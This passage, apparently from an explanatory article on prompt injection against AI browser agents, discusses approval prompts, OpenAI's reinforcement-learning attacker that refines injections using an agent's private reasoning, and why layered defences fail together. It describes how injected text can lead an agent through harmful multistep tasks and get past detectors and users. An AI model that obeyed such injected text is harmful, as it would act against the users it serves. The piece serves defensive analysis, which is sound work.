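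Asking users for approval less often helps only if the agent still asks about the right actions. An approval request for every purchase is predictable and fairly rare, so people may keep reading it, but a request every time data moves from one site to another would soon become routine for anyone who uses an agent to compare prices.

Users can reduce the number of unexpected actions by giving the agent specific tasks. OpenAI recommends this and advises against broad requests, such as telling the agent to review one's emails and take whatever action is needed. A specific task makes it harder for hostile text to pass as part of the job, and gives the user something definite to compare a confirmation with. But the user also has to do some of the planning that the agent was supposed to do.

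### Whether makers expect to solve it

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. A month earlier, Anthropic had called it "far from a solved problem". Neither company withdrew its agent over this. They argue that several imperfect layers of protection can make attacks rare and expensive, as they do with fraud against people.

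OpenAI's main addition to those layers is an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find injections. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the text before settling on a final version. Because OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, it expects its own attacker to stay ahead of theirs.

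The automated attacker found the resignation attack, and the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Layering defences can make a successful attack much less likely. Suppose an injection gets past the model 1 time in 50, a page detector 1 time in 5, and the user 1 time in 2. If these layers fail independently, the attack works 1 time in 500.

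But the layers are unlikely to fail independently. An attacker who revises a text until it gets past the model will often get it past the detector the same way, as happened with BrowseSafe-Guard. Text that gets past the model because it resembles a routine step will probably look routine to the user too. Origin limits and blocked sites add more protection than another detector would, because better wording doesn't help an attacker reach a site that the browser blocks.

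Outside opinion has varied with the latest results. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported experts describing the risks as "a feature not a bug". After Anthropic published its figures for Opus 5, The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved injection in browsers. The evidence shows only that attacks on one model no longer succeed in its maker's test. A fixed set of scenarios cannot settle OpenAI's prediction, which was about attackers who keep adapting.

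Roesner and Kohlbrenner draw the most cautious conclusion. They expect models to improve but say they cannot give the guarantees that a browser's architecture can, and that relying on users' attention won't work. They want browsers to keep agents separate for each origin and to reserve certain sensitive actions for real users, through an interface the agent can't operate. Until browsers have such designs, Roesner and Kohlbrenner "would go so far as to recommend that users avoid them."

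They based this advice on products from early 2026. A stronger model alone does not resolve their concern, which is what an agent can do once an injection works. The advice seems too broad for Firefox's summaries, which could not act on a page or read another tab. It is much more persuasive for an agent that works in the user's everyday browser while signed in to their email. Someone who wants an agent to read forums or compare laptops can get most of the benefit with their email signed out.
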